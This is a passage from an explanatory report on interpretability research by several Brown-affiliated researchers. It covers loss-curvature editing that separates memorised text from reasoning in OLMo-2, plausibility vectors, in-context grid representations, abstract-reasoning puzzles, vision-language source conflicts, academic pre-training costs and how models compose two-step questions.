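The method found features that favour large numbers, but they did not closely match the neurons. One responded to later dates, including one in Roman numerals, but strongly favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, so it acted more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A more surprising feature favoured even numbers after odd ones and was also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

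The team concluded that the method can find relevant structure without the laborious experiments but gives a less clean picture than the original. They had selected features using only one prompt, and they suggested that averaging over many might remove some of the distractions. Merullo and Hanna also co-wrote an 18-author post on circuit research with Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

### Separating memorised text from reasoning

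In his doctoral papers, Merullo mostly studied one task at a time. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) asked whether some parts of a model's weights serve mainly to recite memorised text, whatever its subject.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. If the loss is shaped like a narrow valley, the curvature is high across the valley, where a small step raises the loss steeply, and low along the floor, where the loss changes little. Near a low point, a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes the curvature in every direction.

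H is far too large to calculate for a modern model, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, it needs only two smaller tables, which they collected from about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. A describes the numbers entering the matrix, and G describes how sensitive the loss is to the numbers coming out. Their main directions, vⱼ for A and uᵢ for G, provide a way to split the weights:

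W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ, the product of the strengths of its two directions. The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training text is public.

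Removing the low-curvature components targets memorisation because the curvature is averaged over many examples. A direction that matters greatly to one memorised passage matters little to thousands of others, so its average curvature is low, while directions that many kinds of text rely on keep a high average. Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature, but it looked at one example at a time.

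The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After a rival method that learns from examples of text to forget, the model still completed 60% of the quotations.

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ranking components by size, using the singular value decomposition from *Talking Heads*, worked almost as well on the quotations, at 17.5%. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a smaller model, where the figures were 27.7% and 39.6%.

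Merullo and colleagues then measured how much of its original accuracy the edited model kept on other tasks:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its recall of facts fell most for the rarer kinds. Accuracy fell by 78% on companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

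The gap between answering from memory and answering from a source text resembles the BLOOM result, in which removing feed-forward networks did much less damage when the answer was in the prompt. As in Merullo's doctoral work, the Goodfire researchers split weights into components and remove some to test what they do. The new step is choosing the components by average curvature, which lets the researchers compare many abilities at once without first finding a circuit for each.

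The paper leaves open why the model gets worse at arithmetic. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may use a precise general method that depends on rarely used directions. Choosing which layers to edit still required examples of memorised text. The researchers also do not claim to have erased the memorised material, which is likely to resurface with further training.

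## What have Michael Lepori, Tian Yun and Apoorv Khandelwal worked on, and where are they now?

Michael Lepori, Tian Yun and Apoorv Khandelwal were all doctoral students at Brown in the most recent sources found. Those sources don't show that any of them has finished the degree, and they list no thesis titles or new jobs. Much of their research is about whether a model that solves a multi-part problem does so by working through the parts.

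### Michael Lepori: what models represent, and what they use

Lepori studied physics and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, then worked for a government contractor and two start-ups. At Brown his advisers are Pavlick and Thomas Serre, a visual neuroscientist.

A network that detects blue circles might work out colour and shape separately and then combine them, or it might go directly from the pixels to "blue circle". Researchers usually test for compositionality with new combinations, such as red circles, but Lepori told the Carney Institute for Brain Science that compositionality is about how the network's representations are structured. A network could represent colour and shape separately and still fail a behavioural test like the one with red circles.

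*Break It Down*, which Lepori wrote with Serre and Pavlick in 2023, uses pruning to look for that structure. Engineers developed pruning to shrink networks by removing unneeded weights. To study the blue-circle detector without retraining the network, a researcher would search for a small set of weights that can identify colour when all the others are set to zero, then do the same for shape. If the two sets, or subnetworks, are distinct, the network has probably divided the task into parts.

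The search could also find weights that can identify colour but don't do so in the full network. Deleting the colour subnetwork would help check this, by showing whether the network can no longer identify colour but can still identify shape. Khandelwal and Pavlick cite the study in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) as evidence that networks can learn compositional structure without special symbolic machinery. Lepori also turned the approach into NeuroSurgeon, a software toolkit for finding subnetworks.

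His later work relies more on models' internal representations. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether models distinguish probable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, from improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable ones (with yesterday). Earlier researchers had tested this by comparing the probabilities models assign to sentences, which proved unreliable because many other things affect a sentence's probability. Lepori and his colleagues, including Roma Patel, by then at Google DeepMind, examined the models' representations instead.

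They took pairs of sentences that differ in category, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and one about baking it inside a sigh (inconceivable). For each pair, they subtracted the model's representation at the end of one sentence from its representation at the end of the other, then averaged the differences. For probable and impossible events, the result is:

v = average of (r_probable − r_impossible)

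To classify a new pair, they measured how far each sentence's representation lies in the direction of v. The sentence whose representation lies further should describe the probable event.

The researchers derived the vectors from one set of sentences and tested them on three others. One of those sets included pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probability on every pair of categories. They were much less reliable in smaller models.

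The distinctions emerged in the same order with increasing model size, further training, and later layers. The first was between inconceivable events and all others, followed by probable versus impossible, probable versus improbable, and finally improbable versus impossible. Young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones.

Lepori and colleagues then used three of the vectors to predict how people would classify events. Their examples from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, include these:

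| Someone is about to… | People who called it possible | Prediction from the vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, but the vectors also predicted people's answers better overall. In an exploratory analysis, the vector separating impossible from inconceivable events correlated with how easy a sentence was to imagine, so people may recognise nonsense partly by trying to picture it. Most of this evidence is correlational, though an early test suggested that adding the vectors to a model's internal state can steer what it writes.

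In 2026, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues published *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The paper is about how a model can have a representation and not use it. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid, and the prompt listed the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. Other researchers had found that a model's representations of the words gradually come to match the layout of the grid.

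Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the model could use the grid. After the walk, they gave it solved examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", then a new word to apply it to. The words' ordinary meanings didn't help. Four open models got at most about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid. That is weak even for the one-step rule, because choosing any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%.

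Some of the models scored above 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so they could often learn the rule itself. In another experiment, models could continue a walk that was already part of their own response. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new response, although their representations of the grid were about equally good. The researchers call representations that a model has but doesn't use "inert".

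They also tested GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Newer models have since replaced them. Some of these models did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid.

Timing may be part of the problem. In the earlier paper *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2025) gave the example of John, who is going fishing and walks over to the bank. A model may answer yes when asked whether John can use a cash machine there. They argue that the model has to work out which kind of bank is meant before it uses that word to process the end of the question, and that errors occur when these steps happen in the wrong order. Merullo suspected a similar delay in the circuit for coloured objects.

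In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found that a better prompt can help. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, they put complete worked examples before the problem, each with its own random walk, assignment of words to squares and solved moves. Lepori and colleagues had tried worked examples without success, but their examples reused the same assignment of words, which may have encouraged copying.

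The new examples improved accuracy in nine models. They moved the representation of the grid into a different part of the model's internal state but didn't make the representation more accurate. Compared with erasing a random part of the same size, erasing the grid information did more damage when the examples were present. The representations in Lepori's experiments therefore seem to have been at least partly usable when the prompt showed the model how to use them.

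The February 2026 ACL paper lists Lepori's affiliation as Brown and includes a note that he did the work while at Google DeepMind, without specifying his role there. An undated profile in Serre Lab's *Lab Members* describes him as a doctoral student.

### Tian Yun: abstract reasoning and conflicting inputs

Yun came to Brown for a master's in 2020 and began a doctorate in 2022, with Pavlick and Chen Sun as advisers throughout. Yun's CV gives an expected finish of May 2026 and lists a summer at Google in 2022, under two co-authors of Yun's grid-world study, and an internship at Meta from June to October 2025. The CV seems to predate the end of the Meta internship, because it lists a paper published in July 2025 as under review. The latest evidence of Yun's affiliation is an April 2026 paper, which lists Brown.

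The July 2025 paper responds to Gendron and colleagues, who claimed that language models are not "abstract reasoners" because the models did poorly on puzzles that require finding a pattern in a few examples. In one puzzle, some objects switch on a light. A brown cube turns it on, a yellow sphere doesn't, and a brown cube together with a blue cylinder does. It is unknown whether the blue cylinder alone would turn it on, because the cube could have done so by itself.

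In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) first confirmed the poor results. Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 26% on a text version of the light puzzle, below the 33% expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice version of RAVEN, a set of puzzles about patterns of shapes, it scored 13%, about the same as guessing.

They then trained only the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers for the rest of the network, and kept all the later layers frozen. The model now solved both kinds of puzzle almost perfectly, about as well as when the researchers adapted all its layers. The frozen layers could evidently do much of what the puzzles required when given input in a suitable form. A third set of puzzles, ARC, remained difficult, which the researchers put down to its complexity and very long prompts.

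They found the same pattern with pictures. They kept the language model frozen and trained a new image encoder on the light puzzle, and accuracy reached 96% on familiar kinds of examples. The unadapted model had scored 26% from perfect written descriptions of the same scenes. The new encoder received each object already cut out of the picture, and accuracy fell to 76% when it had to process whole images.

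The adaptation did not necessarily carry over to other datasets. Within RAVEN, training on one type of puzzle helped the model with a harder type, but mostly by making it familiar with the words and symbols in the puzzles. After this training, the model needed only 80 examples of the harder type to compete with a model trained on all 8,000. The benefit was almost as large when the researchers had shuffled the answers in the first set, which left no logic to learn.

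Whether the model counts as an abstract reasoner depends on how much adaptation the term allows. Yun and colleagues compare the frozen layers to a traditional database, which can apply abstract rules but needs its data in a particular format. Being unable to read another database's files wouldn't count as a failure to reason. They acknowledge the comparison is loose, since training the embedding layer may add some task-specific processing as well as change the format.

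They also argue that the failure without training matters a great deal to someone who wants a tool that works on new tasks immediately, but is weaker evidence about whether a model resembles a person, because people also adapt to new environments. The results support this narrower criticism of the original test, though a system that needs thousands of examples to read each new kind of puzzle is still far from flexible.

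Yun's other recent work examines models that take both images and text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), Hua, Yun and Pavlick paired an image of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", then asked models about one or the other. Models often favoured either the image or the caption regardless of the question, and which one they favoured varied by model. The researchers also found "router heads", attention heads that promote the answer from the requested source. Adjusting these heads could improve performance.

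Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested 11 models to find out how they keep the sources apart. They scored each model as follows:

selectivity = share of answers from the requested source − share from the other source

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model has no preference for the requested source. The best models came close to 1. Many models receive special markers showing where an image begins and ends, and those generally did better.

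The markers explained only part of the selectivity. In three of the best models, selectivity fell but stayed above zero when the researchers removed the markers and labels or swapped them between image and caption. The models could still report what was in the image, but their accuracy on captions dropped to around chance. Representations of images are easy to tell apart from those of text, but nothing about a sentence makes it a caption rather than other text. When the researchers called the caption "text", one model hardly needed the markers.

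Lepori also worked on a related conflict, between the image a model is given and what it learned in training, in *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The models' early layers favoured the object's usual colour, and later layers moved towards the colour in the picture.

### Apoorv Khandelwal: training costs and two-step questions

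Pavlick and Sun advise Khandelwal, as they do Yun. According to an undated personal page, Khandelwal is a fourth-year doctoral student and was supported by a Brown fellowship from 2022 to 2025. The page lists no internships, and its newest paper, on how models combine functions, dates from October 2025. The ICML 2026 website also lists this paper, by Khandelwal and Pavlick, but without affiliations.

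Before that paper, Khandelwal led a project on whether university researchers can afford pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), he and his co-authors, including Yun and Merullo, surveyed academics about their computing resources and measured how fast various models would train on the GPUs, or specialised chips, that universities have.

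Their main example is Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four GPUs could do the same job in 18 days:

64 GPUs × 3 days = 192 GPU-days

4 GPUs × 18 days = 72 GPU-days

The smaller setup takes six times as long but uses about 2.7 times fewer GPU-days, which the researchers round to three. The 18 days is probably an estimate from shorter runs, because all their experiments together took 2,000 GPU-hours, or about 83 GPU-days, and training Pythia-1B in full would have used 72. The result is encouraging for a lab with four GPUs and one model to train, but the lab would have to wait 18 days to learn whether an idea had worked.

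The paper on combining functions returns to Lepori's question about parts of a task. Suppose a model has to give the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*. If x is the film, f finds its director and g finds a person's birth year, the answer is g(f(x)):

*Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models fail four two-step tasks when they can do each step separately. The failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Reasoning helped but did not remove the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini failed 18% of the time, while GPT-4o, a model of the same generation without the extra reasoning, failed 49% of the time.

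To see how models reach the right answer, the researchers converted the internal state after each layer into words, as Merullo had done with "Poland" and "Warsaw". They focused on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters and found two patterns.

In one task, the model had to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish. For "bogus", the steps are "authentic" and then "auténtico". The English opposite typically appeared midway through the process, before the Spanish answer, so the model seemed to take the two steps in order. In the film task, the director's name almost never appeared, and the model seemed to go directly from the film to the year. Most examples clearly fitted one pattern or the other, and the pattern a task followed was only weakly related to accuracy.

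The best predictor was the arrangement of the model's vectors for words. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed step, t, that leads from the input to the final answer:

vector for *Cape Fear* + t ≈ vector for "1942"

The same t has to work for other films and their directors' birth years. The better a single step fitted a task, the weaker the sign of the intermediate answer. Across 12 tasks, this fit accounted for 65% of the variation in how strongly the intermediate answer appeared, and results were similar in four other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a relationship it has learned well as a single unit, and combines smaller steps when it has no such shortcut. They did not test whether training causes this, or whether taking both steps helps a model with unfamiliar combinations.

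The director's name might also be present in a form their method cannot detect. A second way of reading the internal state gave broadly similar results, but the link with the fixed step was weaker, accounting for 30% of the variation. To test for a causal role, the researchers also took the internal state from a prompt asking for a word's opposite in German and inserted it into a prompt asking for a different word's opposite in Spanish. The model became less likely to give its original answer and more likely to give the Spanish opposite of the word in the German prompt. It was therefore using the English opposite to reach its answer, at least in this task. The effects were smaller in two tasks about companies.
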